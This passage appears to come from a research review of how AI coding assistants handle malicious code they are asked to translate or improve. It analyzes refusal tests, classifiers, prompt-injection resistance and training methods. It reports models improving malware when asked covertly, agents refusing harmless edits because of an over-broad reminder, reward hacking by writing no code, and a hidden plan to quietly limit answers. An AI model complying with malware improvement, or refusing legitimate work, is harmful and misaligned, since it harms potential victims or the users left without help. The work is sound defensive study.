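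### The same file, judged and transformed

These results show that models can often recognize malicious code when asked to judge it, but not how often they would notice the same code while translating or refactoring it.

Asking a model whether code is malicious tells it to look for harm, as the safety instruction did in Shao and colleagues' repackaging test. Many detection systems also take steps that an assistant might not take during an ordinary transformation. For example, Trident needs a record of the program running in a sandbox, and Malaika examines suspicious functions one by one.

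Malicious files also presumably make up a far larger share of these test sets than of the files an assistant sees. *CASHEWS* (2026), a tool that prepares source files for model-based detectors, was tested on 4,884 npm files, half of them malicious. Project Ire's published rates imply that about 55% of its hard files were malicious. An assistant that flagged harmless files as often as Cisco's scanner did in MalSkillBench would interrupt more than a third of ordinary requests.

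Comparing published detection rates with refusal rates does not solve the problem, because the tests usually cover different files and models. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), who also developed SkillGate, found that two agents explicitly recognized a danger in only 1.99% of runs when they loaded malicious skills during ordinary tasks. GPT-5.4 mini caught 80.4% of malicious skills when asked to judge them. The large gap suggests that the task matters, but the models and skills also differed.

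A matched experiment would give the same model the same files in separate conversations, once with a request to judge and once with a request to transform. The model would have the same tools and settings both times. Suppose the results for 100 malicious files were as follows:

| | Warned or stopped while translating | Translated without comment |
|---|---|---|
| Judged malicious when asked | 15 | 65 |
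| Judged harmless when asked | 2 | 18 |

The model translated 83 of these invented files without comment. It had recognized 65 of them as malicious when asked, so failure to recognize the harm could plausibly explain only the other 18.

The experiment would also need harmless files of similar length and subject, including some that use the network or delete files for good reasons. If the model called 30% of the harmless files malicious when asked, some of its correct verdicts on the malicious files might reflect general suspicion. Researchers would also need to repeat each request. A third request, asking the model to describe the code and then translate it, could help show whether the model had failed to examine the code or had understood it and not raised a concern.

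A limited search found no published experiment of this kind. Shao and colleagues came closest with their repackaging test, but they never asked the models only to judge whether the code was malicious.

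## Safeguards and tests in deployed coding assistants

Some tests that developers run on their own coding assistants come close to the matched experiment just described. With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. Several recent cards include tests of malicious use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In these tests, Anthropic runs the same model on the same requests twice, once with added instructions to watch for malware and once without.

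### One model with and without the instructions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 divides the test cases into three groups:

- Overt: the user openly asks for something malicious, such as new ransomware.
- Covert: the user asks for a routine improvement, such as better error handling, to a file that contains malicious code. Neither the request nor the file name suggests malware.
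- Dual-use: the files are similar to the covert ones, but the user has a defensive purpose, such as reporting on what the malware does. The model should help.

The covert cases most closely resemble ordinary requests to transform malicious artifacts. Claude had its usual tools for running commands and reading and editing files. The added instructions are ones Claude Code normally uses. The first is an extended system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's request. It helps the model identify defensive work and tells it not to improve malicious code. The second is a short reminder to consider whether a file is malicious, attached to the contents of each file the model reads.

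| Model | Added instructions | Overt requests refused | Covert requests refused | Dual-use requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | No | 80.00% | 77.00% | 54.33% |
| Sonnet 4 | Yes | 98.89% | 95.33% | 79.33% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | No | 95.56% | 52.42% | 87.00% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 100% | 96.31% | 91.64% |

Without the instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused nearly all the overt requests but complied with almost half of the covert ones. With them, it complied with fewer than 4%. The files were the same, so if the extra refusals came from recognizing malware, the model could recognize it in most of the files it had earlier agreed to improve. But as in Shao and colleagues' repackaging test, it may not have looked for malware until instructed to. Anthropic added both instructions together, so the effect of the reminder alone is unknown.

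Sonnet 4, by contrast, refused covert requests almost as often as overt ones even without the instructions, which counts against the idea that models judge only the wording of a request. But it completed only about half of the dual-use requests, so it seems to have given the user's stated purpose too little weight. It may have reacted to malicious code whatever the purpose, and so turned away people who were trying to study malware. Sonnet 4.5 was much more helpful to those people but also much more willing to improve malware.

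Both models refused covert requests far more often than the models in RMCBench refused to translate malicious code. This is weak evidence of progress because the files, tasks and scoring all differ. Also, without the added instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused fewer covert requests than the older Claude model.

### A rule that would pass the test

The added instructions treat analyzing malware as acceptable and improving it as forbidden. An agent could therefore do well on the covert and dual-use cases without judging any file, simply by analyzing everything and editing nothing:

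| | Improve a malicious file | Analyze a malicious file | Improve a harmless file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that recognizes malware | Refuses | Helps | Helps |
| Agent that refuses every edit | Refuses | Helps | Refuses |

The two agents differ only in the last column, and the Sonnet 4.5 card has no results for harmless files. Sonnet 4.5 cannot have refused every edit, because developers were already using it in Claude Code with both instructions in place and would have found it useless. Its 96.31% result must therefore depend at least partly on what the files contained, but the test could not measure how often the instructions made it refuse to edit harmless code.

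Anthropic also does not describe the names and comments inside the covert files. The file names did not reveal the code's purpose, but a function name or comment might have. The result is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 responded to the files' contents when told to inspect them, but it cannot show whether the model understood what the code did or relied on lexical cues.

### Later versions of the test

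Anthropic introduced a different version of the test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and later made small changes to it. For Claude Opus 4.6, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes, it used 49 malicious prompts and 61 that were either dual-use or completely benign. Each prompt ran ten times. The arrows show the change after Anthropic added the system prompt and the reminder:

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Dual-use and benign requests completed |
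|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 83.20% → 99.59% | 91.75% → 95.59% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.80% → 97.35% | 93.07% → 96.52% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 63.06% → 95.10% | 96.56% → 98.20% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 69.39% → 96.73% | 84.92% → 86.07% |

With the instructions, all four models refused more malicious requests and completed slightly more legitimate ones. The extra refusals are therefore unlikely to come from a general rise in suspicion, at least for the kinds of legitimate work tested. Anthropic's examples of that work are scanning a network, testing a website for vulnerabilities and analyzing data from a penetration test (an authorized attack on a system to find its weaknesses). If few of the 61 prompts involve editing an existing file, the test could still fail to detect an agent that refuses to edit harmless code.

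For Opus 4.6, the number of malicious runs without a refusal fell from about 82 to 2. This is a large improvement, but each prompt was run ten times, and runs of the same prompt are not independent tests. The original 82 failures could have come from as few as nine prompts.

The newer version is less informative about transformation requests because it reports a single refusal rate for all malicious prompts. Anthropic's examples of these prompts are helping to create malware, writing code for attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, and developing software that monitors people without their consent. These sound mostly like requests for new programs. Anthropic does not say how many of the prompts involve existing code, and the Opus 4.6 card has no separate result for covert requests.

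Combining the two kinds of request could hide a serious weakness, since a model that refuses nearly all explicit requests may still readily improve a malicious file. In a different test, run without extra safeguards, Anthropic gave its models 150 coding requests that its usage policy prohibits. Sonnet 4.5 refused 98.7% of them, but only 52.42% of the covert requests under similar conditions. Opus 4.6 refused all but one of the 150, and by then Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning that scores were too close to perfect to distinguish recent models.

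The cards also leave out how Anthropic scored replies that both made the change and warned the user. Someone with an infected project could send the same request as in a covert case, and a refusal that did not mention the malicious code would leave them in danger.

### Mythos Preview and its successors

The online notes *Claude Code* summarize results from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organizations in April 2026:

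| Model | Reminder | Malicious requests refused | Dual-use and benign requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | No | 96.72% | 92.75% |
| Opus 4.6 | No | 83.31% | 93.84% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 80.94% | 97.47% |

These figures are secondhand, and it is unclear from the notes whether the runs included the longer system prompt. Comparing Mythos Preview with Sonnet 4.6 does not isolate the effect of the reminder, because the model changed too. Opus 4.6 is a better comparison, since neither it nor Mythos Preview had the reminder. Mythos Preview refused about 13 percentage points more of the malicious requests than Opus 4.6 and completed about one point fewer of the others. In this test, the newer model therefore seems to need less prompting to refuse malicious requests, with little loss in completing the others.

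The reminder may not explain the gap between Opus 4.6's 83.31% and the 99.59% it reached earlier with both instructions, because Anthropic added tasks between the two tests. According to the notes, these included ransomware requests that earlier models failed to refuse. Harder tasks could also help explain why Sonnet 4.6 refused only 80.94% with the reminder, while all four models in the earlier card refused at least 95% with both instructions.

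Later cards show that the balance between refusing and helping is still shifting. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also had a higher rate of false refusals. In other tests, Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns earlier in a conversation, for instance by asking what the work was for before starting, which is a sensible response to dual-use code. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5, though more recent, scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests.

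All these results come from Anthropic's models in Anthropic's own agent, so they don't show how OpenAI's or Google's assistants would handle the same files. They also suggest caution in comparing agents from different companies. In *Beyond the Payload*, Claude Code resisted infected projects better than Codex did. If the reminder was active in those runs, part of that advantage may have come from the reminder rather than the model.

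### When the reminder stopped harmless work

In April 2026, a developer complained on the forum Hacker News about using Anthropic's managed agents to generate code for work. In *Regression*, the developer reported that an instruction to check for malware followed every file the agent read. The agent spent time and tokens on the check and concluded that the code was harmless, but then interpreted the instruction as a ban on writing any code and stopped. Anthropic charged for each of these sessions.

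If the account is accurate, the agent correctly judged the code harmless but refused anyway, the reverse of a model that recognizes ransomware and translates it. The wording of an instruction caused the refusal, but that instruction came from the company's software, not from the user or the code.

Rentier Digital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read* (2026), a personal blog post, describes a similar report on GitHub. A developer had five subagents, helpers that an agent starts for parts of a job, working on the same set of changes. Three refused to continue and two finished. The post attributes the refusals to both an imprecise reminder and a new model. The reminder banned improving code without explicitly limiting the ban to malware. Claude Opus 4.7, released on April 16, follows instructions more literally than its predecessor. An earlier model might have inferred that limit, but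 Opus 4.7 applied the ban as written.

This explanation fits the symptoms, but Anthropic had not confirmed it when the post appeared. It also doesn't account for an earlier report of the problem, which according to the post was marked as fixed in February 2026, two months before Opus 4.7 came out. If that date is right, the reminder was already causing refusals with older models. Literal reading could have made the problem worse without being its original cause.

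The post also cites a developer who recorded 10,040 reminders in 32 days, none attached to malware. With that many reminders, one mistaken refusal per thousand would stop the agent about ten times. The post estimates that the reminders waste 5.3 million tokens a month, or more than 500 each. The reminder has fewer than fifty words, so most of those tokens would have to come from something else, such as the model's analysis or repeated processing of the same text.

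Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* addressed broader complaints that spring about worsening answers. It traced them to three changes and reported that all three problems were resolved by April 20. A limited search found no public reply about the malware reminder.

These refusals were hard to predict from the test results for earlier models. The instructions had slightly improved completion rates on dual-use and benign work, and at launch Anthropic described Opus 4.7's overall safety profile as similar to that of Opus 4.6. A useful additional test would run a large set of ordinary edits to harmless projects, with and without the reminder. It would need long sessions with many files, because an agent that reads one file and makes one change has few chances to make a mistake.

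### Classifiers around the model

Developers can also check requests and replies with separate classifiers, models trained to detect particular kinds of content. An input classifier examines the main model's input, including the user's request and sometimes accompanying files and tool results. An output classifier examines what the main model writes. Depending on the system, a positive result can block the exchange, alert the main model or send the request to a different model.

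A classifier can catch harmful code that the main model does not refuse to translate, because the classifier only has to judge the content, not help the user. The main model has to decide whether to object while also completing the translation. An output classifier also checks the translated program itself, however neutral the request was.

A classifier still has to infer what code does, and it may rely on the same lexical cues as the main model. If both miss the same files, the classifier adds little protection.

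Anthropic reports tests of Sonnet 4.5 with and without classifiers against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a file or web page. In 500 test cases where agents used tools, the model resisted 96.0% of attacks alone and 99.4% with classifiers, so successful attacks fell from about 20 to 3. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, classifiers stopped a smaller share of the attacks that had succeeded without them, and resistance rose from 78.0% to 82.6%. The results show that a second system can catch attacks the model misses. They don't show how well a classifier would detect malicious code that a user wants transformed, because these classifiers looked for instructions aimed at the agent.

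Classifiers can also block harmless work. According to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, users reported a surge of false positives in April 2026 from the classifier that enforces Anthropic's usage policy in Opus 4.7. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, one user described policy errors after asking for trivial edits, such as changing a setting from true to false. The user said the errors became more frequent, even when repeating the same request. This is a single unverified report, but nothing in such a request could plausibly look dangerous. If a classifier caused the errors, it may have reacted to other material sent with the request.

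A classifier's block and the model's own refusal need different fixes. Rewriting the reminder could help an agent that had misread it, but an overcautious classifier would itself have to be adjusted.

Testing is even harder when a system sends some requests to another model. Some flagged requests to Claude Fable 5 are sent to the weaker Opus 4.8. When the evaluation company Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, this happened on roughly 8% of tasks, most of them science questions, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. The company counted the replacement answers, so its published score for Fable 5 partly measures Opus 4.8. Another evaluator, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the replacement answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. It also reported refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Anyone testing malware translation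 on such a system would have to record which model answered each request.

Researchers can do this only if the switch is visible. Anthropic originally planned to limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing advanced language models without telling the user. Willison recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that, after an outcry, the company apologized and promised to send these requests visibly to Opus 4.8. That policy did not concern malware, but a similar hidden safeguard could make a deliberately limited answer look like a failure to understand the code.

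Developers can also adjust what a classifier blocks without changing the main model. Fable 5.1's safeguards cover the same kinds of risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5's, but Anthropic now lets the model search source code for vulnerabilities.

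## Explanations for the weight given to wording

In Anthropic's tests, a few added sentences made the same model refuse many more requests to improve malicious files. In other experiments, rephrasing a request or renaming things in a program changed the response, even though the code's behavior stayed the same. At least five explanations could account for this. More than one may be true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions:

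| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Safety training consists mostly of requests in ordinary language | Models refuse described malware more than supplied malware, and training on code narrows the gap |
| Models judge harm in code poorly | A model that translates a malicious file also fails to identify it when asked |
| Models detect harm, but the signal does not lead to refusal | A harm signal is present during the original request, even when the model complies |
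| A routine task directs models to finishing it | A model identifies a file when asked to judge it but overlooks the harm while translating it |
| Wording is legitimate evidence of purpose | Wording matters a lot when behavior is ambiguous and little when it is clearly malicious |

### Safety training on requests in words

Chen and colleagues pointed out that public safety-training data lacks malicious code, which could explain RMCBench's low refusal rates for translation. RedCode's results fit this explanation less well, because its agents rejected risky operations more often when they received the operations as code.

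The way developers reward refusals may also make wording important. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the intent the prompt implied. In one example, o3 fully answered one prompt but refused another that asked for the same dangerous information in slightly more suspicious words.

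OpenAI's newer method, which it used for GPT-5, judges the reply instead:

*reward = helpfulness × safety*

Both scores run from 0 to 1, so a seriously unsafe reply earns nothing however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, this training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on openly malicious prompts about the same. Judging the reply seems well suited to transformation requests, because translated ransomware is the same program whatever the user said about it. However, the test prompts were a broad sample of safety-related ChatGPT use, so the result is weak evidence about supplied code.

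Training on malicious coding requests is a more direct test. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) trained nine open models on the 10,084 malicious prompts mentioned earlier, mixed with about 10,000 ordinary programming tasks. The training data left out logic bombs, a kind of malware that waits for a date or event before doing damage. Average rejection of logic-bomb prompts still rose from 17% to 40%, compared with 28% to 55% on a test of the kinds of malware in the training data. The models had therefore learned something more general than a list of malware types.

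The models also rejected more prompts from four outside benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 32.4 percentage points on the benchmark where training helped most, and 19.7 points across all four. Both averages appear too high, because the gains for the nine models in their table average 25.2 and 15.3 points. The published figures match the totals divided by seven instead of nine.

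RMCBench was one of the four benchmarks, but the paper gives a single score for described and supplied code together. All the RMCBench percentages are consistent with a set of 256 prompts, although the full benchmark has 473. If the researchers chose the 256 at random, about 103 of them would supply code. After training, the best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, failed to reject only 25 prompts, so it would have rejected at least three quarters of those 103. This would strongly support the explanation. But if the 256 prompts were all descriptions, the result is not evidence about supplied code.

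The effect on harmless work is only partly known. Average scores on two coding tests fell by 0.5 to 3.9 points for eight of the nine models and rose by 3.3 points for the ninth. Scores would have fallen much further if a model had begun to refuse ordinary programming tasks. But Zhou and colleagues report no test of false refusals, so the models may have become more likely to refuse legitimate security work.

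*PurpCode* taught a model to reason from written safety rules. In the first stage, the model answered prompts with access to the rules and to hints about the security flaws each prompt might lead to. The rules required it to analyze the user's intent and then decide whether it could safely help with all or part of the request. The researchers kept the answers that passed automatic checks and trained the model to produce them when given only a short safety reminder.

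The second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies. Here the researchers found that models could earn a full reward for secure code by writing no code at all. They therefore gave refusals only 0.8 of the full reward on these tasks. These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| | Before training | After learning rules | After reinforcement learning |
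|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to requests for help with cyberattacks | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| Safe replies to attacks by university teams | 96.1% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| Harmless cybersecurity prompts answered | 90.1% | 93.9% | 97.9% |
| Short harmless prompts answered with secure code | 83.9% | 84.7% | 97.3% |
| Coding test, HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| Coding test, MBPP+ | 68.5% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

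The model already gave safe replies to nearly all the malicious requests, so these tests could hardly show whether the rules helped it recognize harm. The clearest gains were in answering harmless prompts and avoiding vulnerable code. On one security test, the share of secure code rose from 39.6% to 98.4%. SafeCoder, an older method in the same comparison, reached 97.9% but answered only 26.3% of the harmless cybersecurity prompts. Safety training can therefore make a model much more cautious about code without making it refuse more legitimate requests, but this depends on the method.

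Many of *PurpCode*'s training prompts supply code. Of about 69,000 prompts meant to produce vulnerable code, some 21,000 gave the model harmless code to continue and another 21,000 asked it to process code that was already vulnerable. However, none of the published results covers requests to transform malicious code separately. The two training studies show that more relevant training data can change how models respond to coding requests, but not whether it makes them respond to malware supplied as code as they do to malware described in words.

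### Difficulty judging harm in code

A model may also translate malware because it does not recognize that the program is harmful. If so, it should fail to identify the same file as malware when asked directly, and a reminder to look for malware should make little difference.

Some earlier results fit these predictions. Misleading names can make models misdescribe harmless programs. Microsoft's Project Ire missed most of its hardest files, and the safety instruction in Shao and colleagues' repackaging test helped Qwen2.5-72B much less than it helped stronger models.

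Other results are evidence that poor judgment is not the main cause. Instructions to check for harm greatly increased refusals by Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An instruction cannot give a model a new ability to read code, so these models must already have been able to find grounds for refusing in most of the files, whether in the operations or in lexical cues. Poor judgment therefore more plausibly explains failures to refuse well-hidden malware than failures to refuse openly malicious files.

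### A harm signal that does not lead to refusal

A model could also represent something as harmful and comply anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that activations at the end of a harmful instruction still reflected the harm when the model complied.

The researchers then used the harmfulness signal alone to detect harmful requests that Qwen2 had accepted because of persuasive language. It identified 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The signal also changed little when the researchers retrained models to accept harmful instructions. Such retraining seems to alter how a model responds to harmful requests more than whether it recognizes them.

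*HARC* (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling; Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two signals in more detail and then trained them together. It found the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B much as the earlier paper had, by comparing average activations for 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts at the end of the instruction and at the end of the full prompt.

The cosine similarity between the two directions would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were unrelated. In Llama, the similarity was highest around layer 12 and much lower in layers 20 to 28. By layer 27, the two directions were close to unrelated, so a prompt could activate one without the other.

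Chua, Wu and colleagues also examined three kinds of attack that had produced harmful replies. In the first, the harm signal was active before the reply began and the refusal signal was not, as this explanation predicts. In the second, only the refusal signal was active. In the third, which presented a harmful request in the form of code, neither signal was active. The second result is puzzling because the model complied despite an active refusal signal. The two signals evidently do not determine the response by themselves.

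The researchers repeated the measurements over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The harm signal was now strong for both attacks in ordinary language and weaker for the attack in code form. They conclude that the model recognizes harmful content while writing it. They may be right, but they found the harmfulness direction for replies by comparing harmful text with harmless text, so that direction could partly reflect subject matter or vocabulary.

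To train the signals together, they added a penalty for harmful prompts that failed to activate both:

*penalty = max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r)*

Here *h* and *r* measure how strongly the prompt activates the harmfulness and refusal directions, and *m* is the level that each should reach for a harmful prompt. Suppose *m* is 0.5, *h* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.1. Then *h* is high enough, but *r* falls short by 0.4, so the penalty is 0.4. For a harmless prompt, any amount by which *h* or *r* exceeds zero adds to the penalty. Similar penalties apply to the beginning of the reply. Other parts of the training keep replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's and teach explicit refusals.

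The table compares the method with ordinary training on the same prompts and refusals. The first two columns show how often attacks succeeded, and the last shows how often the models refused harmless prompts in a benchmark called XSTest:

| Model and training | Three attacks in ordinary language | Attack in code form | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 45.7% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
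| Llama, ordinary refusal training | 5.8% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama, HARC | 2.7% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 70.4% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, ordinary refusal training | 17.4% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen, HARC | 6.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

HARC stopped most of the attacks in ordinary language and reduced false refusals on this benchmark, with little change in general ability. This supports the idea that a weak connection between harm and refusal causes some failures. However, the comparison with ordinary refusal training does not show how much of the benefit came from the coupling, because HARC also had the component that preserved harmless replies. That component may explain some of the drop in false refusals.

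The attack in code form was the exception. HARC strengthens existing signals, and this attack produced very little signal to strengthen. For harmful requests that look like code, the failure seems to come earlier, when the model judges the request. Before HARC training, the attack succeeded 68.8% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B, about twice as often as against the less capable 8B version. The larger model was presumably better at working out what the disguised request asked for, but that did not lead it to refuse.

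The results for ordinary refusal training also support the explanation based on training data. This training made attacks in ordinary language much less successful but made the attack in code form more successful against both models, so the refusals learned from prose did not carry over to code. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Combining HARC with training on preferred and rejected replies reduced the success rate of the attack in code form to 6% against Llama and 19% against Qwen. But Qwen became more vulnerable to attacks in ordinary language than it had been with HARC alone.

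Both papers study requests made in words. Even the attack in code form is a request arranged to look like code, not a program that does harm when it runs. Neither paper shows whether the harm signal is active when a user supplies ransomware and asks the model only to translate it.

### Attention to the assigned task

The harm signal might also be missing because the model never checked the code for harm. A request to translate a file specifies what to produce and how to judge success but doesn't mention safety, so a model could process every line correctly without evaluating the program's purpose.

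If this explanation is right, a prompt that makes checking part of the job should produce large gains. The added instructions in Anthropic's tests and in the repackaging test did so, as did dual reasoning, the prompt that made GPT-5.4-mini examine an instruction for offensive language before writing code. The explanation also fits the finding that agents warned less often when running an infected project's tests than when setting the project up, even when they had opened the infected file during the test runs.

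But Anthropic's safety instructions told the model not to improve malicious code, in addition to directing its attention. Without these instructions, Sonnet 4.5 may have noticed the malware but lacked a clear rule about what to do. Sonnet 4 also frequently refused covert requests without any added instructions, which is evidence against a general effect of routine tasks.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tried to separate failures to notice a risk from failures to act on it. They tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task. When a model gave an unsafe reply to a dual-use prompt, they showed it the prompt again and asked how it should respond. If the model chose to answer without limits, they counted the unsafe reply as a failure to detect the risk. If it chose a limited answer or a refusal, they counted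 the reply as a failure to follow its own policy.

Both kinds of failure were common, but their proportions varied greatly between models. GPT-5.4 more often gave unsafe details even though it could identify that its answer should be limited. Models with similar overall safety rates could fail for different reasons, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover all models.

The original prompt asked the model to complete a task, while the second question asked it to think about how to respond. GPT-5.4 may have detected the risk in the original prompt without this leading it to refuse, or it may have assessed risk only when asked. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Its prompts are also in ordinary language rather than code, although some ask the model to edit or translate text supplied by the user. Testing this explanation on malicious code would require the matched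 experiment described earlier, in which the model is asked to judge and to transform the same files.

### The same insecure code with a stated reason

An experiment on emergent misalignment suggests that models can consider a request and code together in a sensible way, although wording has so far appeared mainly as a source of error. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe and retest the original 2025 experiment, *Emergent Misalignment*.

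In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models on requests for help with programming. The answers contained insecure code that the user had not asked for, with no warning. The trained models later praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers compared three sets of training data:

| Request | Code in the answer | Broad misalignment on standard questions |
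|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming task | Insecure, without a warning | Yes |
| The same task | Secure | No |
| Insecure code for a stated legitimate purpose, such as teaching | The same insecure code | No |

The first two sets have the same requests, so the difference in the code must have caused the difference in the models. The first and third have the same code, so the difference in the requests must have mattered too. Betley and colleagues suggested that the third set is consistent with an assistant that has no bad intentions. An assistant that secretly gives a user unsafe code looks malicious, while one that gives a teacher the flawed examples they asked for is being helpful.

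*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) offers a related explanation. The researchers trained models with a short added instruction that called for the unwanted behavior, then tested them without it. Models trained this way on insecure code showed much less broad misalignment but still wrote insecure code. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the insecure answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. An instruction that described subtle errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded one that mentioned only writing code did not.

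The protection in the educational version was incomplete. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, misalignment was close to zero on the standard questions. When they put the same questions into a prompt about preparing class materials, similar to the training requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed close to zero with both prompts. In GPT-4o, the effect was much weaker, with 0.3% of answers misaligned. The legitimate reason therefore seems to have confined some of GPT-4.1's bad behavior to contexts similar to its training, rather than removing it.

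These experiments show that what a model learns from code can depend on the request that comes with it. They also show that models can pick up on insecure code without a verbal cue, because the requests in the secure and insecure sets were identical. But the result may not depend entirely on perceived malice. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found some emergent misalignment even after training on answers that expressed unusual but harmless tastes in art and music, so part of the effect could come from learning to give unexpected answers.

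The experiments are also only indirect evidence about transformation requests. They concern the assistant's own intent in writing vulnerable code, whereas a model asked to translate a file has to infer the user's intent from little information, without any retraining. But the basic problem is similar, since a good reason in the request can change how the same code should be interpreted.

### Wording as evidence of purpose

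For dual-use code such as the script that encrypts a home directory, the request may be a model's only evidence of purpose. If the model considered only what the code does, it would have to treat the owner and the extortionist alike, and one of them would get the wrong response.

How much a statement should count depends on who would make it. If we express the chance of malicious intent as odds, meaning the number of malicious users for each legitimate one, the rule is:

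*odds after the statement = odds before × (share of malicious users who would say it ÷ share of legitimate users who would say it)*

Suppose 10,000 people ask a model to translate the encryption script and 100 of them plan to use it for extortion. Half of the legitimate users mention that they want to protect their own backups. The value of this statement depends on how many malicious users say the same:

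| | Legitimate users who mention backups | Malicious users who mention backups | Malicious share of this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of malicious users say it | 4,950 | 25 | 0.5% |
| All malicious users say it | 4,950 | 100 | 2.0% |

The malicious share was 1% before the statement. The statement halves that share in the first row but doubles it in the second, where malicious users have learned that mentioning backups helps. A model that still treated the statement as evidence of a benign user, because it used to be, would now be wrong.

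Few legitimate users would say that they want to lock somebody else's files, so a model can reasonably refuse when a user admits to this purpose. The absence of such an admission is much weaker evidence of a legitimate purpose, because malicious users have a strong reason to leave it out. This difference could explain part of the gap between overt and covert requests, even if models understand the code.

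Stating a legitimate reason for a request does not always make models more likely to help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 conversations from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting replies too vague to help as refusals. They refused 21.8% of requests in which the student mentioned being authorized or taking part in the competition, and 11.6% of the others.

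Students may have mentioned authorization more often when the task was sensitive, which could explain some of this difference. The researchers therefore removed the statements and submitted the requests again, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the statements themselves increased refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models associate claims of authorization with attempts to manipulate them. As in the second row of the table above, such suspicion could be justified if malicious users made these claims more often than legitimate ones, but in this competition it only hurt defenders.

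Models also refused requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" more often, at a rate of 30.5% compared with 11.2%. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they contained different requests and may have differed in more than vocabulary. Predicting refusals from these words and claims of authorization gave an AUROC of only 0.572, barely better than guessing, while using a numerical representation of the whole request gave 0.827. The models were therefore responding to more than these words, although the representation could reflect a request's subject and phrasing as well as its purpose.

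If models used wording only as evidence of purpose, rephrasing a request without changing its meaning should not affect their replies. Uppaal and colleagues tested five phrasings of each dual-use prompt. On average, the replies were all safe for 53.24% of prompts, all unsafe for 21.39%, and mixed for the remaining 25.37%. Evidence of purpose cannot easily explain the mixed replies, since the paraphrases were meant to preserve the prompts' meaning and ambiguity. However, most of the models ran with settings that allow random variation, so some replies might have changed even with an identical prompt.

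### When a stated purpose should count for little

Stated purposes are easy to invent. A user can claim in one sentence to be a teacher, a security researcher or the owner of a computer, and the model usually has no way to check. Such a claim is more useful when it has to fit other evidence in the project, which might include lesson plans or a written agreement to test a company's systems, although a determined attacker could fake these too. Campbell and colleagues point out that in professional security work, authorization is explicit, tied to a person's role and open to audit. An assistant with access to records of that authorization would have much better evidence than the user's claim alone.

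Some program behavior also has few innocent uses. Suppose that 90 of every 100 people who ask a model to improve a complete ransomware project are malicious. A statement that halves the odds of malice, as the mention of backups first did, would lower the malicious share only from 90% to about 82%, because the program's behavior is already strong evidence of malice. A model that accepted the request because the user sounded professional would be giving wording too much weight.

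The possible damage matters as well as the probability. Even if most people who wanted to improve ransomware were researchers, the others could do great harm with a working improvement. A researcher can often make progress with an explanation of what the program does, while an attacker benefits from the improved program. Anthropic's distinction between analyzing malware and improving it follows this logic. It lets a model help many legitimate users without deciding whether each one is honest.

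Changing the task may also be safer than giving a vague version of what the user asked for. In Uppaal and colleagues' tests of dual-use prompts, 52.06% of direct answers were unsafe, as were 58.14% of general answers that stayed on the original request. The rate was 18.65% when models turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. For a malicious artifact, a safer task might be to explain the danger or help remove the malicious part. This would also help a user who had downloaded an infected project by accident and had no purpose to declare.
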